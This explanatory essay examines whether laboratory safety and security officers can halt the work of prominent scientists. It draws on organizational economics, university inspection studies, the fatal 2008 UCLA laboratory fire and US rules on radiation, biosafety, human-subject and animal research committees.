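# Can Safety and Security Officers Stop the Work of Star Scientists?

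## What does it take for an officer to stop a scientist?

Organizations that do dangerous or sensitive research employ officers to keep it safe and secure. The officers inspect laboratories, train staff, guard materials and data, and sometimes tell a researcher to stop. This is harder when the employer badly wants to keep the researcher. Halting that person's work delays money or prestige for the whole organization, and the officer may have to defend the decision to managers who outrank both the officer and the researcher.

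### The people involved

A university's environment, health and safety (EHS) office inspects laboratories for all kinds of hazards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has a similar office, the Division of Safety, which is responsible for the safe conduct of all biological research in NIH's own buildings. A biosafety officer specializes in infectious and genetically modified material. A radiation safety officer is the person named on a radioactive materials licence as responsible for radiation safety. Security officers control who may enter a building and who may see restricted information. In many companies, a chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for protecting data and computer systems. Banks and some other companies have a chief risk officer (CRO), who oversees the risks the business takes.

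The principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who leads a laboratory and is formally responsible for it. Under the draft biosafety rules in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the PI makes the first assessment of the risk, picks the containment facilities, trains and supervises the staff, and reports accidents. Much of what an officer knows about an experiment therefore comes from the person running it. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) must approve most of the work before it begins, though it may delegate lower-risk reviews to some of its members. The committee has at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution. The biosafety officer inspects, investigates accidents, gives technical advice, and reports problems to the committee and the institution. NIH's list of the officer's duties is open-ended, but it does not include the power to order work to stop.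 Officers in other fields have different legal powers.

### Who decides, and who really decides

People with the right to make a decision often don't control it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave economists the standard explanation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they attribute the gap between the two to differences in what people know.

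In their model a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at the outset. Each can spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who has found out picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. A superior who has not found out approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blind could land her with something far worse and because his favourite is, on average, still worth something to her. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

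*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her own favourite, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to investigate. The middle term covers the cases in which she holds the right to decide and he does the deciding. Put in some numbers: if she is informed one time in five and he is informed nine times in ten, his proposal goes through 72 percent of the time, though she could have overruled him on every occasion. If she were informed three times in five, and he worked just as hard, the figure would drop to 36 percent.

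In a research organization, the subordinate is the scientist and the superior is a dean, a vice-president or a chief executive. The model has no safety officer, but one would fit most naturally in *E*, because an officer who inspects and reports makes it easier for the superior to know what is happening in the laboratory. The officer's influence then depends on whether the superior understands and believes the report, and a grand title does little to help with either.

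Several of Aghion and Tirole's further results favour the scientist. A superior with many people to oversee learns less about each of them. A superior who has to decide quickly investigates only briefly, so a deadline helps whoever made the proposal. If their interests diverge enough, the subordinate does better to withhold information that would help the superior investigate, so a scientist who expects the dean to dislike an experiment has good reason to say little about it.

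The superior also has good reasons not to intervene. Close checking reduces initiative, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect patient superiors to build a reputation for intervening only on important matters. A dean who declines to back her safety officer over a minor infraction may be acting sensibly. But she needs information to tell minor matters from serious ones, and she may be relying on the scientist for it.

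In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an informed superior loses nothing by overruling a subordinate. They acknowledge in a footnote that who gets their way may also depend on bargaining power and on the organization's wish to keep key personnel. These two factors account for most of the difficulty in stopping a star scientist.

### What gives a star leverage

The term "star scientist" comes from research on the biotechnology industry. Zucker and Darby (1998) recount in *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* that their project counted as a star anyone who by 1990 had recorded more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries or written at least 20 articles reporting such discoveries. Worldwide, 327 people qualified. That definition fits a single field and measures only output. For a safety officer, it is more useful to define a star broadly as a researcher whose output, funding or reputation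 gives the employer strong reason not to lose them.

Money is the most obvious source of leverage. ABSA International (2026), the professional association of biosafety officers, passed on to NIH anonymous comments from its members. One, a biosafety officer with ten years at a university, complained that the official who hands out the grant money and is "recruiting the rock star PIs" also oversees research compliance, and so has an incentive to find everything in order. In that arrangement, the officer's appeal goes to someone whose success depends on the scientist's. This is one aggrieved person's account, and it cannot show how common the arrangement is.

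A star may also know things that nobody else at the institution can check. Zucker and Darby argue that breakthrough knowledge is tacit when it is new. Particular people hold it, and others learn it by working with them or with someone who has. In their earlier *Virtuous Circles of Productivity* (1995), they estimate that the leading bioscientists' knowledge kept its extraordinary value for some 10 to 15 years after the founding discovery of biotechnology in 1973. In the early years the stars guarded their ideas and tended to collaborate within their own institutions. The work is therefore hardest for an officer to assess when it is newest, and the few people able to give a second opinion are likely to be the star's own collaborators.

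Stars can also leave. Zucker and Darby, whose project interviewed more than 100 scientists, executives and officials, concluded that stars know very well what their discoveries are worth and use them to found firms or make deals with existing ones. Commercial ties don't seem to do much harm to a star's scientific work. American stars published more articles, with higher citation rates, while they had ties to firms than before or afterwards. Tenured professors can also resist without leaving. Masten (2024), in *Faculty Privilege*, describes American faculty as having an exceptional combination of job security and decision authority. Stars in companies seldom have tenure, and bargain mainly by threatening to leave.

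An employer that loses a star may also lose some of the output of the star's collaborators. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly, so nobody had chosen the timing of the losses. Their collaborators went on to publish 5 to 8 percent less on average, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined whole fields after the death of an eminent life scientist and found that people who had never worked with the star began publishing markedly more in those fields. Science at large therefore seems to replace a star more easily than the star's collaborators do. But a dean employs some of those collaborators and gains nothing from newcomers elsewhere. A resignation may also hurt her more than these figures suggest, since a star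 who resigns goes to work for a rival.

### Four ways to halt the work

An experiment is easiest to stop before it begins, when a committee or officer can refuse to approve it. If work cannot start or continue without that approval, the refusal is a veto unless someone with the power to override it does so.

An emergency stop interrupts work already under way. It rests on stop-work authority, a written right to order an activity to stop until someone has dealt with the hazard. The officer can act on her own judgement before anyone senior knows about the problem. This speed is valuable, but it also invites an immediate appeal from the scientist.

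Officers can also withdraw a person's access by cancelling a badge, closing a computer account or locking a store of isotopes. This doesn't require the scientist's cooperation, but it singles out one person, and an eminent scientist will probably take it as an accusation.

A stand-down halts all or most work at a site. The head of the organization or the government orders it, so a safety officer can only recommend one. It stops the star's work along with everyone else's, which spares managers the embarrassment of singling anyone out but also stops the work of people who did nothing wrong.

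An objection strong enough to block a proposal may be too weak to stop the same experiment once it is under way. Aghion and Tirole compare a rule of prior approval with an arrangement in which the subordinate starts freely and the superior may intervene later, at some loss. Under the second arrangement, a superior who discovers that she would have preferred another project lets the first one continue unless she would gain more from switching than she would lose by intervening. In an experiment, that loss can include wages for staff and spoiled samples. It is greater when the scientist is a star whom the employer is afraid to offend.

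### A test in three parts

To stop a scientist, an officer must learn of the work in time to act and have the authority to order it stopped. The order must then survive the scientist's appeal to people higher up.

In a hypothetical case, a university virologist brings in $5 million a year, and his laboratory has committee approval to work with one strain of a virus. A junior researcher begins growing another strain, which nobody has reviewed, and happens to mention it to the biosafety officer. The university's safety manual lets the officer close a laboratory for up to a week if she sees an imminent danger. She closes it on Monday. The virologist calls the vice-president for research, who recruited him, and says that the new strain is harmless, that a report to his funder is due on Friday, and that another university has contacted him.

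The vice-president has the right to side with her officer, but she is not a virologist and cannot learn enough about the strain by Friday to contradict the person who knows most about it, so the laboratory reopens on Wednesday. The officer knew in time and had the power to act, but she lost on appeal. She would not have known in time to use that power if the junior researcher had kept quiet. And if the manual had allowed her only to report to the committee, the virus would have kept growing until the committee met.

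The appeal might have gone differently if the argument had been about whether the committee had approved the strain, which anyone can settle by looking at the file. The professor will always sound more convincing than the officer on whether the strain is harmless. Under the NIH draft, research without committee approval is a violation that the institution must report to NIH at once, with a full account within 30 days, and the institution could lose funding. That gives a vice-president her own reasons to keep the door locked. One of ABSA International's respondents wanted to go further and require an outside regulator's consent before work resumes after a major breach, to stop management "from simply overriding their own safety officer."

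The three conditions also affect one another. An officer who expects to lose the appeal may never give the order, and junior staff who have watched her lose may stop telling her about problems. Outsiders can then think the officer failed to act because she was uninformed, when the underlying cause was that senior leaders didn't back her.

### Why the record is lopsided

Published cases over-represent failures because successful interventions often leave no record. If an officer talks privately with a scientist, who then rewrites the protocol, nobody writes a report because no accident has happened. But when an officer fails to stop the work and someone gets hurt, there may be an inquiry, a lawsuit and press coverage for historians to read.

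Case histories can show how an officer's order to stop work holds or fails, but not how often such orders succeed, because they leave out both the officers who prevailed and those who gave in to a star when no harm followed. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates must correct for self-censorship, because people do not propose what they know will fail. Officers likewise hold back orders they know will be overruled. A university with no overrides on file may have strong officers, or it may have officers who stopped giving such orders years ago.

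Official data have so far been of limited help. The public can currently obtain incident reports through the Freedom of Information Act, according to NIH's summary of the proposed changes (NIH, 2026). The draft would require institutions to post their biosafety committees' minutes and all incident reports on a public website, including reports too minor to send to NIH. Comments on the draft closed in October 2026. NIH also plans a national centre to collect voluntary, confidential reports of near misses. Identifying details would be removed, so researchers could count near misses but not learn whether a star was involved. Even full publication would leave out informal conversations between officers and scientists. Routine inspections provide the nearest thing to a fair sample because they include laboratories where nothing has gone wrong.

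## What happens when university inspectors confront eminent researchers?

Twice a year, inspectors at a major research university in the eastern United States checked its laboratories for safety violations. In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022) analysed the inspection records of 236 laboratories in nine departments from 2006 to 2010. The inspectors recorded 5,057 violations, an average of 6.59 per laboratory per year. These included clutter, mishandled chemical waste, faulty fume hoods and missing safety glasses. After each inspection, the laboratory's principal investigator received the findings and instructions to fix the problems.

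### Does rank or money predict violations?

Basbug and colleagues expected the university's most privileged scientists to have the worst records. They measured a PI's status by tenure, which 182 of the 236 had, and a PI's power by the research money he or she controlled each year. Each laboratory had the same inspection team throughout, and inspections followed one protocol and used one form, so a change of inspector cannot explain the results. Most of the models comparing laboratories also held constant the PI's age, sex, race, national origin, doctoral institution, years at the university and publications, and the laboratory's size and department. The table gives the funding estimates, converted from a logarithmic scale, as the effect of doubling a PI's money.

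| Comparison | Extra violations per year (standard error) | Share of the 6.59 average |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured against untenured, no controls | 2.28 (0.81) | 35% |
| Tenured against untenured, with controls | 2.92 (1.35) | 44% |
| Tenured against untenured, with controls and funding | −0.82 (2.47) | −12% |
| PI with twice the funding, with controls | 0.46 (0.21) | 7% |
| Same laboratory, funding doubles | 0.55 (0.30) | 8% |
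| Same laboratory, top 5% for funding against lower half | 5.60 (2.07) | 85% |

The tenure effect disappears once the model includes funding. The new estimate is slightly below zero, with a margin of error from about 5.7 fewer violations to 4 more, so it is weak evidence either way. Tenured scientists tend to have more money, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Basbug and colleagues still count their tenure hypothesis as confirmed, based on the models without funding. It is safer to conclude that laboratories with more money had more violations, and that tenure may have added nothing.

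The funding effect is modest across most of the range. A PI with ten times as much money as a colleague would have about one and a half more violations a year. Because rich and poor laboratories may also differ in unmeasured ways, the researchers compared each laboratory with itself in other years. The estimate was about the same size but significant only at the 10 percent level, short of the usual 5 percent. The pattern was much stronger at the top. In years when a laboratory ranked among the best-funded 5 percent, it had 5.6 more violations than in years when it ranked in the lower half. Between the median and the 75th percentile, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

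Arrogance is one explanation for this, and crowding is another. The comparisons of a laboratory with itself did not control for its size, and a PI who wins a large grant usually hires people. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, found that crowding often resulted from a scientist having more money than space. Many of the problems that inspectors kept finding at the university in the study were also physical, such as broken fume hood sashes or eyewash stations that didn't work. A PI could not repair those without the university's facilities office, which was notoriously slow.

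Basbug and colleagues did not test whether laboratories with more violations had more injuries, and the violation count weights an untidy bench and a failed fume hood equally. Their records do show that some of the university's richest laboratories had persistently high counts despite semi-annual inspections and feedback.

### The third letter

To find out why, the researchers conducted 105 interviews with safety staff, some during the inspection years and others between 2017 and 2019. They did not interview the scientists, so these accounts give only the staff's side. Some PIs denied that the rules had anything to do with safety. Others disputed the specific finding, arguing that there was not much waste in the container or that the experiment didn't require a lab coat. A PI who could do neither might delegate the repair to a student or laboratory manager and take no further interest. One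 coordinator called a professor with a prestigious chair "sort of untouchable". The professor left everything to a laboratory manager, who said the safety training was not going to happen.

Pressure from other professors worked better. One PI had ignored the same findings for several years when his department's safety committee stepped in. He told the committee that he hadn't thought the findings were important. He then began asking questions, and his laboratory improved somewhat, though the coordinator still had to prod him.

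The university sent a series of letters to laboratories that failed two or three inspections in a row. One coordinator said the third letter warned that the university would close the laboratory to research until it had corrected the problems. A postscript added that federal law required the university to tell any federal funders about the halt. According to Basbug and colleagues, the third letter always got a positive response. They also searched the university's records and found that it had never closed a laboratory for safety violations, only for financial misconduct or scientific fraud.

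The lack of closures does not prove that the university was bluffing, since it would never have to carry out a threat that always worked. But nobody had seen it close a major laboratory over safety, and a scientist could ignore the first two letters with little consequence. The postscript was probably the clever part, because a star's leverage comes largely from outside money, and a notice to the funder puts that money at risk.

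### Who decides what is serious?

Huising and Silbey watched a university write its penalties for breaking the rules. The university, which they call Eastern University, is a private research university in the eastern United States. It may well be the one in the inspection study, since both built their safety systems to satisfy the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If so, the two studies corroborate each other less than studies of different universities would. EPA inspectors had recorded more than 3,000 violations at Eastern, all but one of them minor. They were more troubled that they could not work out who was responsible for what. In a legal settlement, the university promised to design a management system within five years, including a description of the consequences for breaking the rules.

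The first version of the consequences was two pages of guidelines. The final one ran to twelve pages, after hundreds of hours of negotiation among academic leaders, the university's attorney, safety staff and people from the laboratories. It sorted incidents into three grades:

- A minor incident was isolated and unintentional, and posed no immediate risk. It led to a conversation, an oral warning or retraining.
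- A moderately serious incident was a limited repeated failure, or an isolated one that posed a moderate immediate risk. The university could issue a written warning or suspend the activity until someone had corrected the problem.
- A very serious incident was intentional, persistent or significantly harmful, or posed a significant immediate threat. The university could close the laboratory, suspend its research funds or dismiss the person responsible.

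On paper, Eastern could stop work for anything above a minor incident. But the department's own safety committee used its professional judgement to grade each incident, and under the rules no incident carried a "mandatory sentence". Minor incidents left no written record unless they came up in an official inspection. One committee member objected that a person could get five oral warnings from five people without anyone realizing that it was a repeat offence. Scientists preferred this system because they feared that keeping records would turn small lapses into serious ones.

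A facilities coordinator gave the committee a half-joking account of how complaints would be handled. A laboratory's safety representative, often a student, speaks to the person at fault and then to the PI. If the PI says "don't bother me", the representative brings in the department's safety coordinator. If the PI says it again, the two of them go to the department head. The head gets the same answer and turns to the department's safety committee, which is "all powerful". Huising and Silbey took this as irony, since the safety committee consisted largely of professors who did not want to be bothered either. The university's lead attorney conceded that nobody was going to tell some professors what to do, and said that their departments would have to do what those professors did not.

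Eastern's head of radiation protection could recall only three cases in more than 25 years that had gone as far as the university-wide committee. In one of them, about 18 months earlier, a scientist had broken rules deliberately and "foolishly put it in an email". That case went to the university's president, who recommended dismissal. Because the email admitted intent, it left little room for the usual argument about how dangerous the work had been. This is one man's recollection, and he did not tell the committee how eminent the scientist was.

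The safety office had more than 50 staff, but its formal role was to assist. Legal responsibility ran from the PI through the department head and dean to the university's senior administrators. That arrangement made sense to the attorney, who worried that professors would otherwise leave safety to their helpers. It also meant an inspector needed other academics' agreement to stop a professor's work.

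### The inspection of Patrick Harran's laboratory

In October 2008 the chemist Patrick Harran had recently moved from Texas to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his group was working in temporary rooms until its new laboratory was ready. University inspectors visited on 30 October. Six days later, as Huising and Silbey recount, the chemical safety officer sent Harran a report with 31 findings. Most concerned things like missing signs, poor waste tags and leftover packing material, but the inspectors also found more flammable and reactive liquid than the rules allowed, and people without lab coats. The problems remained, and Basbug and colleagues report that safety staff did not follow up.

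On 29 December, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician, was using a syringe to transfer t-butyllithium, a chemical that ignites in air. The plunger came out and her synthetic sweater caught fire. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

The inspectors had noticed the missing coats two months earlier, but nobody had ordered any work to stop. Most of the problems they listed would not have justified closing the laboratory. An order to stop only the work with chemicals that ignite in air, until everyone had a coat, would have disrupted Harran's research very little. Huising and Silbey point out that nobody knows why the plunger came out, so better compliance might not have prevented the fire, though a coat might have made the burns less severe.

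The state's workplace safety agency concluded that Harran had "simply disregarded the open and obvious dangers". In December 2011 the Los Angeles County district attorney charged him and the university's governing board, the regents, with wilfully violating safety standards. *UCLA professor and UC regents charged in staff member's death* (2011), in the student newspaper the Daily Bruin, lists three felony counts against each, although later accounts give four for Harran. The case was the first criminal prosecution over an accident in an American academic laboratory. The district attorney dropped the charges against the regents in July 2012 in return for commitments on laboratory safety and a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name, according to the Daily Bruin (2012).

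Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison. Prosecutors did not charge any of the inspectors. In June 2014 he reached an agreement that suspended the prosecution without a guilty plea. Chemistry World's *Out-of-court agreement resolves ongoing lab safety case* lists community service and a $10,000 payment to a burn centre among its terms, and reports that he told the court he was "ultimately responsible" for safety in his laboratory. NBC Los Angeles reported that in September 2018 a judge ruled that Harran, still a chemistry professor at UCLA, had met the terms, and dismissed the charges nine months early over the prosecutors' objections. His clearest professional loss came in 2015, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science dropped his nomination as a fellow after Sangji's family objected.

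### What UCLA's inspectors could do afterwards

*A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, 2014) describes how UCLA changed its inspections after the fire. At the time of the fire, the university did not know how many laboratories or PIs it had. It introduced a common checklist and sorted findings by urgency. If inspectors find an immediate danger to life or health, which now includes working with a hazardous substance without the right protective clothing, the laboratory must correct it on the spot or stop the research. Inspectors return after 48 hours to check on serious problems, and a laboratory that has not fixed them may face closure. Laboratories have 30 days to fix lesser problems.

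If a PI still doesn't act, the safety director takes the matter to the department chair and the dean, and from there it can go to the vice chancellor for research. UCLA's safety office also replaced departing inspectors with people who had research backgrounds, including several with doctorates in chemistry or other sciences. Researchers had been sceptical of the new rules, and safety staff had understood little of what went on in the laboratories. A professor will find it harder to convince a fellow chemist that a hazard isn't real.

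Compliance improved. The share of laboratories needing a 48-hour return visit fell from 38 percent in 2010 to 27 percent in 2012. On unannounced visits, lab coat violations dropped from 7 per 100 research groups to about 1. Gibson and colleagues all worked for UCLA and were describing its programme. They acknowledge that the programme's effect on accidents was not yet established. They do not report the number of closures, so it is hard to know how well the new powers worked on eminent researchers.

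The current policy expressly covers faculty and lets the head of the safety office or a delegate terminate activities that put life at risk (UCLA, 2020). The head does so "in partnership with campus officials", but it is unclear whether those officials have to agree. Another passage authorizes the office's leadership to discontinue any activity that poses imminent danger, but also has them partner with campus officials when an event calls for immediate action. A professor's lawyer could use this ambiguity to contest a shutdown.

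UC Irvine, another campus in the same system, has more explicit rules about restarting work. Its *Escalation criteria and process* lets safety specialists stop work themselves and requires them to tell the department head and the school's assistant dean immediately. Work may resume only after the safety office, along with the PI or department head, has verified the fix. The safety office can therefore block the restart, at least until someone senior overrides it.

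### Texas Tech changes the reporting line

On 7 January 2010, a year after Sangji's death, a compound detonated in a chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech University. A graduate student lost three fingers and suffered burns to his hands and face. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* the following year. The report lists safety accountability and oversight among the main issues. The Board faulted the PIs, the chemistry department and the university's administration for inadequate oversight, according to *CSB* (2011), a report in the trade magazine ISHN. Oversight had therefore failed at each level to which a safety officer might have appealed.

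Someone from Texas Tech later gave a blunter account in *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*, a DCHAS online discussion among safety practitioners. The commenter wrote that the university had left safety to individual researchers and that "individual oversight often meant no oversight".

Texas Tech University's own investigation found violations of more than 20 internal protocols and procedures. Its *TTU Action Plan in Response to U.S. Chemical Safety Board Recommendations* describes the reorganization that followed, which included more inspectors and a new chemical safety committee. The university also moved its EHS office into the Office of Research & Innovation. Safety staff now answer to the administrators who deal with researchers, which ought to make it easier to get a professor's attention. But a research office also wants grants and eminent recruits, the conflict of interest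 that the biosafety officer quoted by ABSA International complained about. UCLA partly separates the two roles. Its administrative vice chancellor issues the safety policy, while unresolved disputes with a PI can go to the vice chancellor for research.

### Officers who collect the waste

Some officers get researchers to comply without threatening anyone. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2014) compared two groups of safety specialists at Eastern who oversaw the same 71 laboratories and had similar qualifications and responsibilities. The biosafety officers reviewed research plans, gave training and inspected once a year, but left the menial work to contractors and laboratory staff. The radiation staff also did the menial work themselves, coming two or three times a month to collect waste, deliver supplies and wipe floors and sinks to test for contamination.

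During the study, researchers raised seven complaints about the radiation staff's rules, all of which the staff settled inside the laboratory. They raised 13 about the biosafety officers, and 11 of those went to managers. Both groups, for example, required closed laboratory doors, which annoyed people who spent the day carrying things in and out. The radiation staff listened, sympathized and came back to check, while the biosafety officers noted open doors at the annual inspection and did not hear the grumbling. When department coordinators asked which regulation required closed doors, the biosafety officers admitted that none did and that the rule was based on their professional judgement. The university dropped the rule and replaced the signs. It also took several tasks away from the biosafety officers and gave one of them, the disposal of contaminated needles and broken glass, to the radiation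 staff, along with extra money and people.

The radiation staff used their visits to build goodwill. They lent a demanding professor their own laboratory during building work, and in return he told them things about his department and others that they could not have learned from an inspection. When a biology department was planning to move several laboratories, a radiation officer offered to pack, move and set up all the radioactive material himself if everyone stopped using it two days before the move. This meant asking several laboratories to halt part of their work at the same time, but they saw it as a favour, and a professor and the department's administrator thanked him afterwards.

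Huising attributes the difference mainly to this menial work. Federal licensing may also have helped the radiation staff, because it gives a radiation safety officer legal backing that biosafety officers often lack. The study tracked complaints, which are a better guide to an officer's standing than to laboratory safety. Because the staff settled everything informally, nobody outside the laboratory heard about a problem they had fixed. The staff valued this, but it left managers with no way to notice when the same laboratory kept having the same problem.

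Scientists also enforce some rules on each other. For *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021), Evans spent 17 months observing a large blood and cancer laboratory. Evans and Silbey identified 33 recurring safety practices and asked what each one protected. The law was meant to protect people's bodies and the environment. The scientists cared about those too, but they also wanted to protect their experiments from contamination and keep their colleagues' trust. They consistently followed 15 of the practices, and in each case they saw a threat to all four. When a postdoctoral researcher found an unrecorded radioactive spill in his equipment, he emailed the whole laboratory and threatened to raise it at the next day's meeting. The person responsible came forward, and a senior scientist lectured them and sent them for retraining.

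Lab coats protected only the wearer's body, so people used their discretion about wearing them. Experienced scientists put one on only for material they considered particularly hazardous, which showed colleagues that they could judge a risk for themselves. Harran's group had been ignoring the lab coat rule. Evans and Silbey studied a single laboratory and relied on its members to identify the threats, and those members may have seen more dangers in the rules they already took seriously. Still, the finding suggests that an officer will have an easier time with a professor if she can show that a hazard also endangers the experiment.

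It also suggests that officers may never hear about some spills. Members of the laboratory often cleaned them up without calling the safety staff. A visit from the officers usually halted work temporarily and embarrassed whoever had made the mess, which gave people a reason not to call.

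## Which laboratory officers have a legal power to stop work?

In the United States, an officer's power to stop an experiment depends largely on what the experiment uses. Federal rules require a hospital to give its radiation safety officer the authority to halt unsafe work. A biosafety officer overseeing work with a modified virus may have no such authority unless her employer grants it. Committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) oversee research on people, and institutional animal care and use committees (IACUCs) oversee research on animals.

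| Officer or committee | What it may stop | Who inside may override it | What the institution risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation safety officer, medical licence | Any unsafe operation, at once | The rule names nobody, but management appoints the officer | Its licence to use radioactive material |
| IRB | New studies, by refusal; approved studies, by suspension | Nobody | Federal funding for research on people |
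| IACUC | New studies, by refusal; approved studies that depart from their description, by majority vote | Nobody, for a refusal; the rule does not say who may lift a suspension | Federal money for the project, and fines |
| IBC | New experiments and changes to old ones, by refusal; no express power to suspend | In effect nobody, for a refusal | NIH money for the project and for other genetic engineering research |
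| Biosafety officer | Nothing on her own authority under the NIH rules | Does not arise | Nothing directly, though her reports can lead to the same losses |
| Responsible official for select agents | Not spelled out; the official acts for the institution | The rule names nobody | Its registration to hold the agents |

### Radiation officers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the use of radioactive material, although in most states a state agency does so under compatible rules. For medical use, section 35.24 of the NRC's regulations requires the licence holder to give its radiation safety officer enough authority, time and organizational freedom to find problems, stop unsafe operations and verify corrections. A hospital's managers could still pressure the officer they appointed, but if they overruled her, they might have to explain to the NRC why she lacked the authority the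 rule requires.

The section applies only to medical licences. A separate rule gives a similar power to officers in industrial radiography, which uses radiation to find flaws in welds and castings. Under the text reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography*, the officer is to "assume control" of corrective action, including stopping operations when necessary. Neither rule covers a biologist who labels cells with a radioactive tracer. The terms of her university's licence and a letter in which management delegates the authority usually give the university's officer the power to stop her work.

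### Committees that a president cannot overrule

Under the human-subjects rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, university officials may reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. The Food and Drug Administration applies the same rule to the trials it regulates, in the eCFR's *Review by institution*. A university president who wants to keep a star scientist happy can therefore ask the board to reconsider a study, but cannot approve it herself.

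Section 46.113 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection Of Human Subjects* also lets a board suspend or terminate its approval after a study has begun, if researchers depart from the board's requirements or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The board must promptly report its decision and reasons to the investigator, the institution's officials and the federal agency concerned. Officials cannot approve a study that the board has not approved, so they cannot restore the approval on their own.

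The animal rules, in the eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, use much the same words to bar officials from approving a study the committee has refused. They limit suspensions more strictly. The committee may suspend an activity only if it departs from the description the committee approved, and only by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum. The institution's responsible executive, called the institutional official, then reviews the reasons with the committee, takes corrective action and reports to the Department of Agriculture and any federal agency funding the work. The regulation has no rule on whether the official needs the committee's consent to lift the suspension, which leaves some room for a scientist with allies in the administration to get it lifted.

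Requiring a meeting also makes the committee slow to act. A veterinarian who finds animals suffering on a Friday evening cannot wait for a quorum, and some universities have given veterinarians more power than the federal rule gives the committee. UC Davis' *Protocol Suspension* lets either the committee or the attending veterinarian suspend animal work over a welfare or safety concern. The University of Maryland's *Suspension of Animal Use Activities* (2024) also lets its veterinarian suspend work, and it allows the institutional official to halt any animal activity alone.

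### The gap in biosafety

The biosafety rules are strong before an experiment begins but weak afterwards. The NIH guidelines (2024) cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or made. For most of the riskier experiments, a PI needs the IBC's approval before starting or changing the work. The guidelines do not repeat the ban on officials approving what a committee has refused. But because the PI needs the IBC's approval, a vice-president could not lawfully approve the work instead.

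Once work is under way, the committee reviews it periodically and reports violations. When someone alleges a breach, the institution, usually through the committee, must take "appropriate action". That could well include stopping the experiment, but the guidelines don't say so, and a scientist's lawyer could point this out. The biosafety officer's listed duties don't include stopping work either. Many institutions don't have to appoint a biosafety officer, because the requirement applies only to those that work at the two highest containment levels, grow modified organisms in volumes above ten litres, or study gene drives, which spread a genetic trait through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would.

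A different law covers "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists because they could severely threaten health or agriculture. The eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* requires anyone who possesses or uses those that affect human health to have a federal certificate of registration, unless they are exempt. Each registered institution names a responsible official. According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, the government must approve this person after a security check by the Attorney General, and the official must be physically present at the site, arrange annual inspections and have authority to act on the institution's behalf.

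The regulation doesn't list stopping work among the official's powers, but under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*, institutions should delegate to the official authority over security, biosafety and incident response, including the ability to bring about changes in "operations, personnel, and facilities". The official should also hold a position that laboratory staff recognize as authoritative. An official with that delegation could reasonably order a freezer locked or a person kept out. Her authority to do so would be general, however, whereas a hospital's radiation officer has explicit authority to "stop unsafe operations".

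### How universities fill it

Where the law doesn't give officers the power to stop work, universities can grant it in their own policies, as UCLA and UC Irvine have done for laboratory hazards generally. These policies differ in how much power they grant. Ohio State University's policy allows a stop-work order after non-compliance, but several offices have to agree and the researcher can appeal. This protects scientists against one inspector's bad judgement, and an order signed by several offices is harder to dismiss as a personal grudge. But the process is slow, and any one of those offices can block the order. It therefore suits a laboratory that has ignored several warnings better than an emergency such as a leak.

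The University of Texas at Arlington describes its IBC as advisory to a vice president. For experiments that need IBC approval under the NIH guidelines, the university must treat the committee's refusal as binding to comply with the terms of its grants. This advisory status matters more for decisions the guidelines leave open, such as whether to halt an approved experiment after a spill, because the vice president may decline the committee's advice without overruling it.

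A university can also revoke a stop-work power that it granted by policy. A vice president who dislikes the rule can have it rewritten, or decide that a particular case is an exception, without asking anyone outside the university, but she cannot rewrite the federal rules for IRBs.

### Why an outside regulator changes the argument

A penalty that falls on the whole institution can protect an officer when a penalty on one project would not. Suppose, using invented figures, that a star brings in $5 million a year and there is a one in five chance he will leave if the vice-president backs the officer who stopped him. Backing the officer then costs the university, on average, $1 million of next year's money. Suppose also that if the vice-president overrides the officer, there is a one in fifty chance that a regulator finds out and withdraws funding. If only the star's grant is at risk, overriding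 the officer costs $100,000 on average, and the vice-president will be tempted to do it. If the regulator can also withdraw $200 million that goes to everyone else, the average cost rises to about $4 million.

Under the NIH guidelines, a breach in one project, whether or not NIH funds it, can lead the institution to lose its NIH money for other recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research. A star scientist with a private donor therefore cannot argue that his experiment concerns no one else. NIH may instead require its own prior approval for any or all such projects at the institution, which is a milder penalty and perhaps a more believable one for that reason. The guidelines also let anyone report a violation to NIH, so a vice-president cannot count on the laboratory's students and technicians to stay silent.

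Collective penalties also give the star's colleagues a reason to side with the officer and tell him to comply, because their own grants are at risk. In an ordinary dispute, they have little to gain from supporting her. The vice-president can also say truthfully that the decision is not hers to make.

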